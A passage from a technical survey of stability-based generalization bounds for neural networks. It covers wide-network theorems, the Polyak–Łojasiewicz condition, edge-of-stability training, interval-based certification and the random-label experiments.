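where g is the gradient of N(x). The term ggᵀ is what linear regression with input g would give, and it is never negative. The other term is at most VPκ²/√m if no residual exceeds V. The objective is therefore nearly quadratic, and its most negative curvature shrinks as the network widens. With V = κ = 1 and 10,000 tanh neurons, it is no lower than −0.008.

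### Almost non-expansive steps

*Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) used this to prove stability for gradient descent on the full dataset. If the curvature between twin runs is never below −ν and α ≤ 1/(2β), the gradient step on the n − 1 shared examples multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 + αν, instead of 1 + αβ. Over T steps the distance grows by a factor of at most e^(ανT), which is at most e ≈ 2.718 when ανT ≤ 1. The convex argument then still works, with a larger constant.

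The network must be wide enough that αTν ≤ 1. The residuals at points between the two runs grow with the distance between them, so ν is of order (1 + distance)/√m, where m is the width. Each step lowers the training loss by at least α/2 times the squared gradient norm, which keeps each run within order √(αT) of its starting point. So ν is at most of order √(αT/m), and a width of order (αT)³ is enough.

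This estimate treats the two runs as if they had trained on unrelated data. Lei, Jin and Ying (2022), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, used the fact that the datasets are twins, which limits the distance to order (αT)^1.5/n. A width of order (αT)² + (αT)⁵/n² is then enough for stability. Their bound on the expected generalization gap of gradient descent is

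(4eαβ/n + 4e²α²β²T/n²) · Σₜ E[R_S(wₜ)].

For SGD, they bound the mean squared distance between the runs by exactly e times the bound for convex smooth losses.

With n = 50,000, β = 1, α = 0.5 and 448 passes (αT = 224), the gap is at most 5% of the training loss averaged over the run. The worst-case bound for full gradient descent on non-convex losses exceeded 1 when αT reached about 11.

### Width, training time and rates

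Stability is useful only if training also succeeds, and that takes more width. Richards and Kuzborskij bound the training loss by the minimum over w of

R_S(w) + ‖w − w₀‖²/(αT),

plus corrections that vanish with width. This is a ridge objective with penalty 1/(αT), centred on the starting point w₀. The guarantee is therefore good if some network close to w₀ fits the data. Their largest correction is of order (αT)^1.5/√m, and pushing it below 1/(αT) takes a width of order (αT)⁵. Lei, Jin and Ying showed that, on average over datasets, the run stays within a bounded distance of a good reference network, which reduces the requirement to (αT)³.

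If the network with the lowest population risk lies within a bounded distance of w₀, however large n and m are, the best αT is of order √n in general and of order n when the lowest risk is zero. The table shows these orders of magnitude for n = 50,000, with all constants set to 1.

| Lowest risk | αT | Width in Richards and Kuzborskij | Width in Lei, Jin and Ying | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
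| above 0 | 224 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 1/√n = 0.0045 |
| 0 | 50,000 | 3 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1/n = 0.00002 |

These rates match those for convex problems. If good networks lie further from w₀, the rates slow to n^(−r/(1+r)) in general and n^(−r) when the lowest risk is zero. The exponent r is at most 1, and it is larger when networks can approach the lowest risk while staying closer to w₀. One pass of SGD achieves the same rates for the average risk over the run, with α of order 1/√n in the general case with r = 1. In that case, full gradient descent needs about √n passes.

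Richards and Kuzborskij also proved that, with early stopping, the risk can converge to the noise level of the targets as n grows. This holds if αT grows as a power of n with exponent below 1 and the best network stays within a bounded distance of w₀.

Networks in practice are much narrower than the theorems require. With 1,000 inputs per neuron, the required eleven million neurons would have 11 billion weights, for a dataset of 50,000 examples. A width of 4,096 allows an αT of only about 16, again with constants set to 1. The theorems also exclude ReLU, the function max(0, u) that many networks use for φ, because its slope jumps at zero. They cover a single hidden layer and bound only the expected risk.

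### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A wide network's objective is nearly that of linear regression with more parameters than examples, so it has a flat floor and is not strongly convex. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition allows for such a floor. It requires that for some μ > 0 and every w,

½‖∇R_S(w)‖² ≥ μ(R_S(w) − min R_S).

Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the squared norm of the gradient is at least 2μ times the excess training loss, which is the training loss minus its minimum. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the excess loss by a constant factor per step. A γ-strongly convex objective satisfies the condition with μ = γ.

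The set of minimizers may also be curved. For a two-layer linear network with one neuron per layer and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the minimizers form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The midpoint between two nearby minimizers on one branch has w₁w₂ > 1 and therefore positive loss, so the loss is not convex even near its minimum. Half the squared gradient norm equals the loss times w₁² + w₂², so PL holds with μ = 2τ² wherever both weights are at least τ in size. PL fails at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. *Fit without fear* (2021) explains that PL, unlike local convexity, is compatible with curved sets of minimizers.

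For a wide network trained with the halved square loss, ∇R_S = (1/n)Σ rᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on example i and rᵢ is its residual. Let K be the n × n matrix of inner products ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩, known as the tangent kernel, and let k be its smallest eigenvalue. Half the squared gradient norm is then at least (k/n)R_S, so PL holds with μ = k/n if k stays above zero during training. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) proves that wide networks satisfy a version of PL in which the minimum is zero, which explains why gradient descent can fit the training data.

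### What PL does for stability

Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, asked how much the loss on a training example changes, on average over datasets, when the algorithm trains without it. If every dataset's empirical risk satisfies PL with the same μ and the algorithm returns an exact minimizer, the change is at most

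2L²/(μ(n − 1)).

This has the form of the strongly convex bound, with μ in place of γ, and it doesn't matter which minimizer the algorithm returns. To see why, let w be a minimizer of R_S and v any minimizer of R_S∖i, the average loss on the other n − 1 examples. Since nR_S is the sum of (n − 1)R_S∖i and the loss on zᵢ,

f(v; zᵢ) − f(w; zᵢ) = n(R_S(v) − min R_S) + (n − 1)(R_S∖i(w) − min R_S∖i).

The gradient of R_S∖i is zero at v, so the gradient of R_S there is ∇f(v; zᵢ)/n, whose length is at most L/n. By PL, R_S(v) is then at most L²/(2μn²) above the minimum of R_S. The same reasoning at w gives L²/(2μ(n − 1)²) for the other bracket. The two contributions add up to at most L²/(μ(n − 1)), half the published bound.

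The identity applies only to the deleted example. The minimizers w and v can lie far apart on the floor, so the loss at another test point can change a great deal. To prove uniform stability, Charles and Papailiopoulos had to assume that projecting the minimizer found on one twin dataset onto the other dataset's floor gives exactly the minimizer found there. They call this assumption "extremely strict" and note that it generally fails when there are infinitely many minimizers, as in any network with more parameters than it needs.

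As with strongly convex losses, stopping with an excess training loss of Δ adds a term of order L√(Δ/μ) to the bound. The step counts that Charles and Papailiopoulos list are only enough to reach Δ of order L²/(μn), for which their theorem gives a bound that scales as 1/√n.

The more serious problem is that μ is too small. The eigenvalues of K average at most G², where G is the largest gradient length, so k ≤ G² and μ ≤ G²/n. If residuals can reach V, then L is GV and the bound is at least 2V², four times the largest possible loss. Richards and Kuzborskij also reject the PL approach as vacuous, because the ratio β/μ grows in proportion to n for typical random inputs. PL thus replaces strong convexity in the proof that training succeeds, but it does not give a useful stability bound for networks that can fit any labels.

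PL also fails when a loss has valleys of different depths. For a small network with output w²x² + wx, Charles and Papailiopoulos proved the same contrast between full gradient descent and SGD as in the two-valley problem. When full gradient descent starts near the ridge between the valleys, changing one example can send it into the other valley, however large n is. SGD with a first step of size 1 avoids this with probability at least 1 − 1/n, because that step usually moves the runs on the original and changed data off the ridge on the same side.

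### Gauss–Newton training

Gauss–Newton methods use the near-linearity of a network directly. They take longer steps in directions where the outputs respond weakly to the weights and shorter steps where they respond strongly. Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, analyzes a version that multiplies each gradient by the inverse of

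a Σₜ JₜᵀJₜ + ωI,

where Jₜ holds the output gradients for the batch at step t, a is a small weight and ω is the damping, which prevents very long steps. After each step, the method moves the parameters back into a fixed region around the starting point if they have left it. The theorem covers deep networks with smooth activation functions.

In place of strong convexity, Cayci assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel K stays above a fixed positive number throughout the region. Without this assumption, distances measured with the matrix above would grow, because the matrix changes at every step and differs between twin runs. The lower bound on the eigenvalue ensures that each step shrinks the difference between the two runs' predictions enough to offset this growth. The loss must also be strongly convex in the prediction, as the square loss is.

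For batches of b examples and infinite width, the resulting ε is of order bT/(ωn), the number of passes over the data divided by the damping ω. Longer training therefore needs more damping to keep ε the same, but for a fixed ratio of step size to a, damping leaves a training error proportional to ω that further steps do not remove.

Further terms appear at finite width, including one of order √(bT)/m^(1/4) for ω = 1. Ignoring constants, this term is below 0.1 after one pass over 50,000 examples only if each layer has more than 2.5 × 10¹³ neurons. The eigenvalue assumption is known to hold for widths of order n² log n, or about 27 billion neurons here, if no two inputs are parallel and the region is small. Practical networks are far narrower than either width.

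Cayci also gives a better trade-off if the accumulated matrix Σ JₜᵀJₜ grows in every direction of parameter space. This condition is hard to meet when the network is nearly linear, because the gradients of the n training examples then hardly change during training and span only about n directions, far fewer than an overparameterized network has.

### Homogeneous networks

A ReLU network with H layers and no bias terms is H-homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^H. Layers that divide their weights by their norm do not count towards H, so a deep network can have a small H. Classification depends only on the sign of the output, so only the direction v = w/‖w‖ of the weight vector w matters.

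Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use this to permit larger steps than the c/t of the 2016 theorem. Their loss is max(0, −yN(x)), which is zero if the sign is right and otherwise equals the size of the wrong output. An SGD step of size α changes the direction v as much as a step of size

α‖w‖^(H−2)

would on the unit sphere. Each step on a misclassified example also tends to shrink the weights, because smaller weights give a smaller loss. For H = 3, if ‖w‖ falls as 1/√t, steps of size 1/√t move the direction only as much as steps of size 1/t. In general, the theorem permits some schedules with average step sizes of order at least t^((H−4)/2), for any H above 2. In their experiment with an 18-layer network on small colour images, steps of order 1/√t trained faster and gave better test accuracy than steps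 of order 1/t.

The gap between population and empirical risk, both measured on the unit sphere, is at most of order T^(q/(q+1))/n. This is the 2016 rate with βc replaced by

q = 4c₂(M + β/H)/R*,

where M is the largest loss on the sphere, R* is the lowest population risk there and c₂ ≥ 1 depends on the step sizes. Since M ≥ R*, q is at least 4. Ma and colleagues illustrate their conditions with the loss (v₁² + 2v₂²)^1.5, for which q is 34 or more. With these constants and n = 50,000, the bound exceeds the largest loss after little more than three passes.

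This proof relies on homogeneity and a lower bound on the training loss, not on the runs contracting. The theorem assumes that the training loss on the sphere never falls below R*/2, which keeps the weights shrinking. The result needs this bound, since a model with a training loss below R*/2 has a generalization gap of at least R*/2. Many standard architectures are homogeneous or can be made so, and the theorem still holds with the kinks of ReLU if they are small. But large networks often fit even noisy labels almost perfectly, which violates the bound.

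### Minimum-norm deep ReLU networks

In linear regression, the shortest weight vector that fits the data has the smallest bound on its average stability. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) studies the same choice for deep networks, taking the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit labels of ±1 exactly. A network counts as stable if, with high probability over the data, its output changes little when a fresh example replaces a training example. The weights may change completely, which suits networks because many different weights compute the same function.

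Their theorem makes three assumptions. For every n, some network with weight matrices of norm at most s fits the data. One layer of the trained network has a weight matrix close to rank one, so it passes on essentially a single number f(x) computed by the earlier layers. Finally, f(x) is stable, changing by at most some ε₀ when one training example changes.

The proof is simplest for a matrix of exactly rank one. The later layers then depend on x only through f(x). Because ReLU layers without biases are homogeneous, the output is C₊f(x) when f(x) is positive and C₋f(x) when it is negative. The training labels determine both constants. For example, if a training input x₁ has label 1 and f(x₁) > 0, then C₊ = 1/f(x₁). A small change in f therefore changes the output only slightly, unless f(x₁) is close to zero. In a minimum-norm network, f(x₁) cannot be close to zero, because the later layers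 would need large weights to amplify it to 1.

For a network with p layers whose k-th matrix has rank one, the output changes by at most

(1 + 8s^(2p−k+1))·ε₀.

With s = 2, p = 10 and k = 9, the factor is about 33,000, so the bound is below 1 only if f changes by less than 0.00003.

Without the rank condition, stability can fail. El Harzli and colleagues construct a three-layer network with two neurons in each hidden layer and two training examples, (½, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1/10) with label −1. The minimum-norm network computes 2x₁ − 10x₂ for non-negative inputs. Replacing (½, 0) with (¼, 0), also with label 1, changes this to 4x₁ − 10x₂, so the output at (½, 0) rises from 1 to 2. The dominant direction of the middle layer depends only on x₂, so f does not change.

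The example does not extend directly to large n. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so it cannot output 1 at both (¼, 0) and (½, 0). A large sample from their distribution almost always contains both points, and then no such network fits it exactly.

Here the minimum norm, the rank-one layer and the stable f together replace strong convexity. Earlier studies that El Harzli and colleagues cite found that trained networks tend towards low-rank layers. But the theorem assumes that f is stable, which is much of what one would like to prove, and that the algorithm finds the global minimum-norm solution. For ReLU networks trained to fit their labels, existing theory guarantees only that very long training approaches weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimum norm, which saddle points and local minima can also satisfy.

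## Stability measured in trained deep networks

The stability theorems for neural networks need very small steps, enormous width or assumptions that are hard to check. Practitioners instead train networks of ordinary width with large steps for many passes over the data. Researchers have studied the stability of such networks by training them several times with one small change and comparing the results.

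### One example replaced

Hardt and colleagues ran such an experiment in their 2016 paper. They removed a random example from the training set, then made a copy of the remaining data in which that example replaced another. They trained the same network on both datasets with the same random seed, which fixes all of a run's random choices, and recorded the distance between the two sets of parameters every 100 steps.

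The experiments used small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits), and the larger AlexNet for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). A recurrent network learned to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a constant step size and no weight decay, dropout or random alterations of the images, so that these could not affect the result.

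The distance between the twins grew more slowly than linearly in the number of steps. With a constant step size, the non-convex bound grows exponentially and the convex bound grows linearly, so both were pessimistic. On CIFAR-10, halving the step size roughly halved the generalization gap after the same number of passes. The convex bound, 2αL²T/n, is also proportional to the step size α. But a network trained with half the step size also learns less in as many passes, which can reduce the gap by itself.

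When Hardt and colleagues trained AlexNet on two datasets that differed in one example, the parameters of the two networks diverged considerably less if that example came at the end of each pass than if it came at the beginning. This fits the burn-in argument, in which the two runs stay identical until SGD draws the differing example. Because the experiment swapped one random example for another, it measured the effect of a typical replacement. Uniform stability is a maximum over all pairs of datasets that differ in one example, so no number of such runs can establish it.

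They also repeated the MNIST experiment with the square loss in place of cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that classifiers usually minimize. Training converged equally well, and both the gap and the distance between the twins were somewhat smaller. The strongly convex theorems do not apply to either run, because neither loss is convex in the weights of a network with hidden layers. Both losses are convex in the prediction, but the square loss has the same second derivative at every prediction, while cross-entropy flattens as predictions become confident. The two losses also have gradients of different lengths, so the same step size moves the weights by different amounts, and this alone could explain a modest difference on one dataset.

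### One bit changed

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 twice with identical data, order and settings, but changed one initial weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass over the data and by 10.42 points after three. By the end both were about 90% accurate.

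They then trained 100 networks, each with a different one-bit change, and compared them with 100 networks that differed in every source of randomness, including all initial weights and the order of the data. The table shows, for this network and several others, the share of test cases on which two networks from the same group gave different answers.

| Model and dataset | One-bit change | All sources of randomness |
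|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| 14 layers, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| 18 layers, ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Recurrent network, Penn Treebank | 17.7% | 17.4% |

The linear model has a convex loss, and copies of it that differed by one bit stayed close throughout training, as the convex theory predicts. With a single hidden layer added, the copies diverged. Copies of the 14-layer network disagreed less when the network was wider, on 3.8% of images at eight times the normal width. Even at that width, changing one bit caused as much disagreement as all the other sources combined.

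A difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ must grow by about 7% per step on average to reach 0.1 within three passes, or about 290 steps. Hardt and colleagues would probably not have seen such a growth phase, because the first step on a replaced example pushes the twins apart by far more than one bit. The distance then has much less room to grow before it levels off.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, disturbed one copy of a network at a chosen moment and then trained both copies with identical randomness. They also found no exponential growth in the distance between the copies over training, for disturbances at least as large as random noise in one weight. They then measured the loss barrier, which is how far the training loss rises above its values at the endpoints along the straight line between the two final parameter vectors. A convex loss never has such a barrier. Disturbing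 a single weight early in training reliably produced one, so the two copies ended in different valleys of the loss, but the same disturbance later in training did not. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, although further pre-training made some language models less stable.

In the theory of Hardt and colleagues, clipping gradients and taking smaller steps both improve stability. Neither change reduced the sensitivity that Summers and Dinneen measured. Reducing the largest step size from 0.4 to 0.1 raised the disagreement between networks that saw the data in different orders, from 10.6% to 11.6%. Smaller steps did reduce the generalization gap in the 2016 CIFAR-10 experiments, so the gap can shrink while the individual networks remain just as sensitive.

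### Different predictions, similar average loss

A step on a replaced example changes the weights by far more than one bit, so training on a dataset that differs in one example should produce a network about as different from the original as one trained with a new seed. This does not contradict uniform stability, which compares losses averaged over the seed.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports that, of 60,000 networks that differed only in their seeds, 36.2% correctly classified a particular CIFAR-10 test image. If two networks are independent, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them is right. Now suppose that replacing a training example changes which seeds lead to a correct answer, but not how many. The expected 0-1 loss on the image is then 0.638 for both datasets, so the replacement has no effect on ε for this image. A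 proof that follows the distance between two runs with the same seed cannot show that the effect is zero, because the two networks differ.

Such differences largely cancel across many images. Jordan found that after 64 passes over the data, a network's errors on different test images were nearly independent, so they tend to average out. For example, 60.7% of the networks classified a second image correctly, and 21.83% classified both correctly, close to the 21.97% expected if the errors were independent. The networks' accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, compared with 0.145 expected under independence. Jordan estimated that the variance of accuracy on the whole data distribution is about 20 times smaller, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points.

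The cancellation is incomplete when training is short. After four passes the standard deviation was 0.56 points instead of the predicted 0.22. Jordan also found real differences in quality between runs when fine-tuning a large language model, and when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

The average loss can be steady across seeds even when the generalization gap is large. The gap depends on how much higher the loss on an example is when the training set does not contain it. Jordan's networks all had the same training set, so comparing them cannot measure this difference. Networks that memorized their training data could have a large gap and still reach nearly the same test accuracy with every seed.

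### The edge of stability

Practical step sizes are also too large for the theorems. The convex bound for SGD requires α ≤ 2/β, and the strongly convex bound requires α ≤ 1/β. Deep networks can train successfully even when α exceeds 2/β, although training on a parabola diverges if the second derivative exceeds 2/α.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) showed that neural networks can keep training at a sharpness where gradient descent on a quadratic would diverge. Sharpness here is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In networks trained with full-dataset gradient descent, the sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/α, where α is the step size. Once it crossed 2/α, the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest direction and the loss jumped, as on a parabola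 that is too steep. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/α, and the loss kept falling over long periods despite short increases.

The pattern held for square loss and cross-entropy, and for fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks. With cross-entropy, the sharpness drops at the end of training, when confident predictions flatten the loss. The step size determines where the sharpness settles. When Cohen and colleagues reduced α from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold.

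Training can avoid the threshold if the step size is small enough, but it is then very slow. When a standard convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would therefore require a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas the same network finished training in 329 steps with a step size of α = 0.16.

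If the loss on every example is β-smooth, the average loss is too, so β is at least as large as the sharpness. At the edge of stability, αβ is therefore at least about 2, and the conditions of both theorems fail. The non-convex bound does not need these conditions, but its expansion factor 1 + αβ is at least about 3. With α = 0.1, β = 20, L = 1 and n = 50,000, the bound for a constant step size exceeds 1 after 12 steps.

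Step sizes of c/t do not help either. If β = 2,227.6, L = 1 and n = 50,000, the 2016 bound for 100 passes stays below 1 only if c is less than about 0.0015. The step sizes then sum to less than about 0.024. The network in the example needed a sum of 14.9, about 600 times as much, to reach 99% training accuracy with tiny steps.

Twin runs need not separate quickly when these conditions fail. A shared step would multiply the difference between them by 3 only if the loss curved downward with second derivative −2/α. Along the sharpest direction, the loss curves upward with second derivative about 2/α, so a shared step multiplies the difference by about −1, which flips its sign and hardly changes its size.

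Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the sharpness stays near the threshold. Suppose the parameters oscillate around a point w̄ along the sharpest direction u, so that w = w̄ + xu. If s is the sharpness at w̄, the gradient of the training loss at w is approximately

∇R_S(w̄) + s·x·u + ½x²∇s.

The sign of x alternates from step to step, so the middle term averages out. The last term has the same sign at every step, so gradient descent also moves in the direction that lowers the sharpness s. The larger the oscillation, the faster the sharpness falls, until it is below 2/α and the oscillation dies down. This correction depends on third derivatives, which do not appear in an analysis that only assumes an upper bound β on the curvature. The theory describes one run averaged over its oscillations and does not bound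 the distance between two runs on twin datasets.

In SGD the sharpness of the full training loss usually settles below 2/α, and it is lower for smaller batches. Each SGD step follows the loss of its own batch, however, and in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) measured batch sharpness, which is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged with weights proportional to the squared gradient length. On image data, batch sharpness rose to 2/α and stayed there across a range of step sizes, batch sizes and architectures. In a later experiment in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), it reached about 183 when the threshold was 200 and each batch had 100 examples. The theorems need a β that covers every batch, so β must be at least as large as batch sharpness, and ordinary SGD also trains at or near the limit α = 2/β.

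### Certifying stability by computation

If no usable β exists, one can try to compute how far a specific training run could move. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, October 2026) does this without requiring convexity, smoothness or a limit on the step size. The method treats the seed as fixed, so training is a deterministic function of the data.

The method first bounds all the parameter vectors that training could produce if someone replaced up to k of the n examples with arbitrary ones. During training, it tracks an interval for each weight instead of a single number. At every step it computes the lowest and highest gradient that any such replacement could cause, and widens the intervals to cover both. Gradient clipping limits how much each replaced example can contribute. With a learning rate of α = 0.05, a clipping limit of 0.1 and 200 steps,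 no weight can move more than 1.0 from its starting value, even if all n examples are replaced.

Next, it passes a test example through the network, with weight intervals in place of weights, to get lower and upper bounds on the loss. The losses of any two networks in the set differ by at most the gap between these bounds. The average gap over a separate validation set, plus an allowance for sampling error, bounds the average change in loss. The certificate for k + 1 replacements covers every dataset within k replacements of the observed one, and all the twins of each such dataset.

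The remaining step accounts for the other datasets that the distribution could have produced. The expected generalization gap depends on the stability averaged over all of them, but the certificates start from one. Let Uₖ be the bound on stability for datasets within k replacements. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use the largest value of Uₖe^(−bk) over all k, where b is a small constant. This is an upper bound on a smoothed measure of stability that changes by at most a factor e^b when one example changes. McDiarmid's inequality, applied to the logarithm of that measure, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the expected gap is at most

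maxₖ(Uₖe^(−bk)) · exp(b√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nb²/8).

With b = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the correction factor is 3.9 for every n. The validation estimate can also fail with probability 0.05, so the whole guarantee holds with probability at least 0.9. The certificate for k replacements also covers any smaller number of replacements, so a few values of k are enough. Computing certificates for 100 values took two to four seconds for models trained on 500 examples for 100 steps.

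The experiments used four kinds of data, and the trained part was small in all of them.

| Task | What they trained | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons: two interlocking crescents of points in a plane | A small network with hidden width 16 | 25 to 3,200 |
| MNIST: odd or even digit | One hidden layer of 4 to 32 neurons on 50 features computed from the pixels | 500 |
| ImageNet: animal or not, from ten classes | One to five hidden layers of 16 neurons on the output of a frozen 18-layer network | 500 |
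| Tweets: hate speech or not | One hidden layer of 16 neurons on the output of a frozen language model | 500 |

The certified bounds were much tighter than other guaranteed bounds, in places by orders of magnitude. On half-moons they were also competitive with numerical estimates of the older bounds, though these estimates are not guaranteed to hold. The estimate of Kuzborskij and Lampert's data-dependent bound was consistently not a valid upper bound. The point where the loss could change most on half-moons lay far from any data, which shows why worst-case bounds over test points are so loose.

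On ImageNet, the bounds became looser as the number of hidden layers grew from one to five, because they use a separate interval for each weight. Suppose two weights can each lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, but training always keeps them equal. Their difference is always zero, while the intervals allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Each layer and each training step multiplies intervals that already contain such impossible combinations. Larger batches and tighter clipping reduce the problem. But a tighter bound does not necessarily mean a smaller generalization gap, because it may only reflect a smaller error in the intervals.

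For the language models (Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B), the certificate covers only the small classifier on top of the frozen model. It assumes the frozen model was fixed before the 500 examples were drawn, so it does not cover any effect those examples may have had on that model's training.

The main theorem bounds the expected gap. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also derive a bound for a particular dataset, but this bound relies on the 2002 argument and is looser by the same factor of √n. For n = 500 and δ = 0.05, it is more than 55 times the largest change in loss that replacing the whole dataset could cause. They suggest using the sharper 2019 concentration bounds instead.

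Better intervals alone would probably not extend the method to networks like the 14-layer one that Summers and Dinneen trained. With a fixed seed, the certificate compares individual networks at each test point and allows the worst replacement for that point. If different replacements produce networks as varied as different seeds do, then many of the images that the network gets wrong would be classified correctly after some replacement. Even an exact calculation of this kind of stability under the 0-1 loss could then give a value close to the network's full 10% error rate. To do better, a certificate would have to average over seeds, as the original definition of uniform stability does.

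## True labels, random labels and the limits of worst-case stability

Computing uniform stability exactly would not explain why deep networks generalize, because the same training procedure also fits random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with the same SGD settings, once with the true labels and once with every training image given a random label from the ten classes. The table shows the results without weight decay or random cropping.

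| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

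With random labels, every network fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the test set. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The convolutional networks also fitted images of pure noise. As Zhang and colleagues randomized a larger share of the labels, the training error stayed at zero while the test error rose steadily towards 90%. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on a million random labels from 1,000 classes, without any tuning.

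Explicit regularization does not explain the difference between the two runs. Weight decay and random cropping together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them. With weight decay, the Inception and fully connected networks still fitted the random labels, although AlexNet did not.

### One stability value for both runs

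Uniform stability bounds the expected generalization gap on every data distribution, including images with random labels. Under the 0-1 loss, the small Inception network has a gap of about 0.90 on random labels, so its ε is at least about 0.90. The same worst-case ε applies when the network is trained on the true labels, where the gap is only 0.14. Zhang and colleagues conclude that uniform stability is a property of the algorithm alone and cannot distinguish the two runs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that the definition also does not favour any particular form of model.

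The same conclusion follows without an experiment for any algorithm that fits every training set exactly. Suppose there are k classes and the training set does not contain the input x. At x, the model predicts at least one of the classes with probability at most 1/k. If we replace a training example with x, labelled with that class, the new model always predicts this label at x, so the loss on this example falls by at least 1 − 1/k. This is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.999 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, however large n is.

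This also explains why the 2016 theorem for non-convex losses covers only short training or tiny steps. Once SGD has run long enough to fit random labels, ε really is close to its maximum, and every correct bound must be too. (Hardt and Recht, who proved that theorem with Singer, are also co-authors of the random-label paper.)

### Why ridge regression escapes

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, in the classical account of generalization, a learner that can only produce simple models must have high training error on random labels, because its population risk on them is high. Ridge regression with a fixed λ behaves this way.

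Let the targets be independent coin flips worth 1 or −1. The vector of fitted values is Hy, where H = XA⁻¹Xᵀ has the leverages on its diagonal. Averaged over the coin flips, the empirical risk is

1 − (2 tr H − tr H²)/n ≥ 1 − 2d_λ/n ≥ 1 − 2κ²/(λn),

since tr H is the effective dimension, d_λ ≤ κ²/λ. With κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the training loss is at least 0.996, whereas a model that always predicts zero has a loss of 1. The population risk is at least 1, and by the earlier bound for ridge regression the expected gap is at most about 0.004.

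That bound of 0.004 holds and is informative for all targets of size 1, true or random. The two runs differ in training loss, which is low for true labels if some short weight vector fits them and close to 1 for random labels.

When λ shrinks to κ²/n, which is 0.00002 here, the inequality no longer rules out an exact fit. The stability bound 2κ²M/(λn) is then 2M, which is vacuous.

### Average stability separates the runs, but mostly by restating the gap

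On-average stability equals the expected generalization gap, so it is about 0.14 for the small Inception network with true labels and about 0.90 with random ones. It separates the two runs, but it explains the difference only if one can bound it without first measuring the gap. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2016 that theorists had found such bounds hard to prove.

Kuzborskij and Lampert's data-dependent bound uses the population risk and the curvature at the starting point, but when that point is random, neither depends on the labels on average. Lei, Jin and Ying's bound for wide networks contains the training loss summed over the run. This sum is larger for random labels because the loss takes longer to fall, so the bound is correctly larger for random labels than for true ones, but only for networks with millions of neurons.

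In linear regression, the bound κ²‖w‖² for the shortest exact fit w also ranks the runs correctly. If the true labels are ±1 and come from a weight vector of length D, the bound is at most κ²D². With random labels, ‖w‖² is at least n/κ² on average, so the bound is at least n on average. But κ²D² is at least 1, the loss of a model that always predicts zero, so the bound is vacuous even for the true labels. The final step of Rangamani and colleagues' bound replaces ‖w‖ with ‖y‖/τ, so their bound no longer ranks the runs either, because ‖y‖ = √n for any ±1 labels.

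*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) attributes such failures to bounding the distance between parameters instead of the change in the learned function. For models that fit their training data exactly, the resulting bounds can be vacuous or insensitive to important differences.

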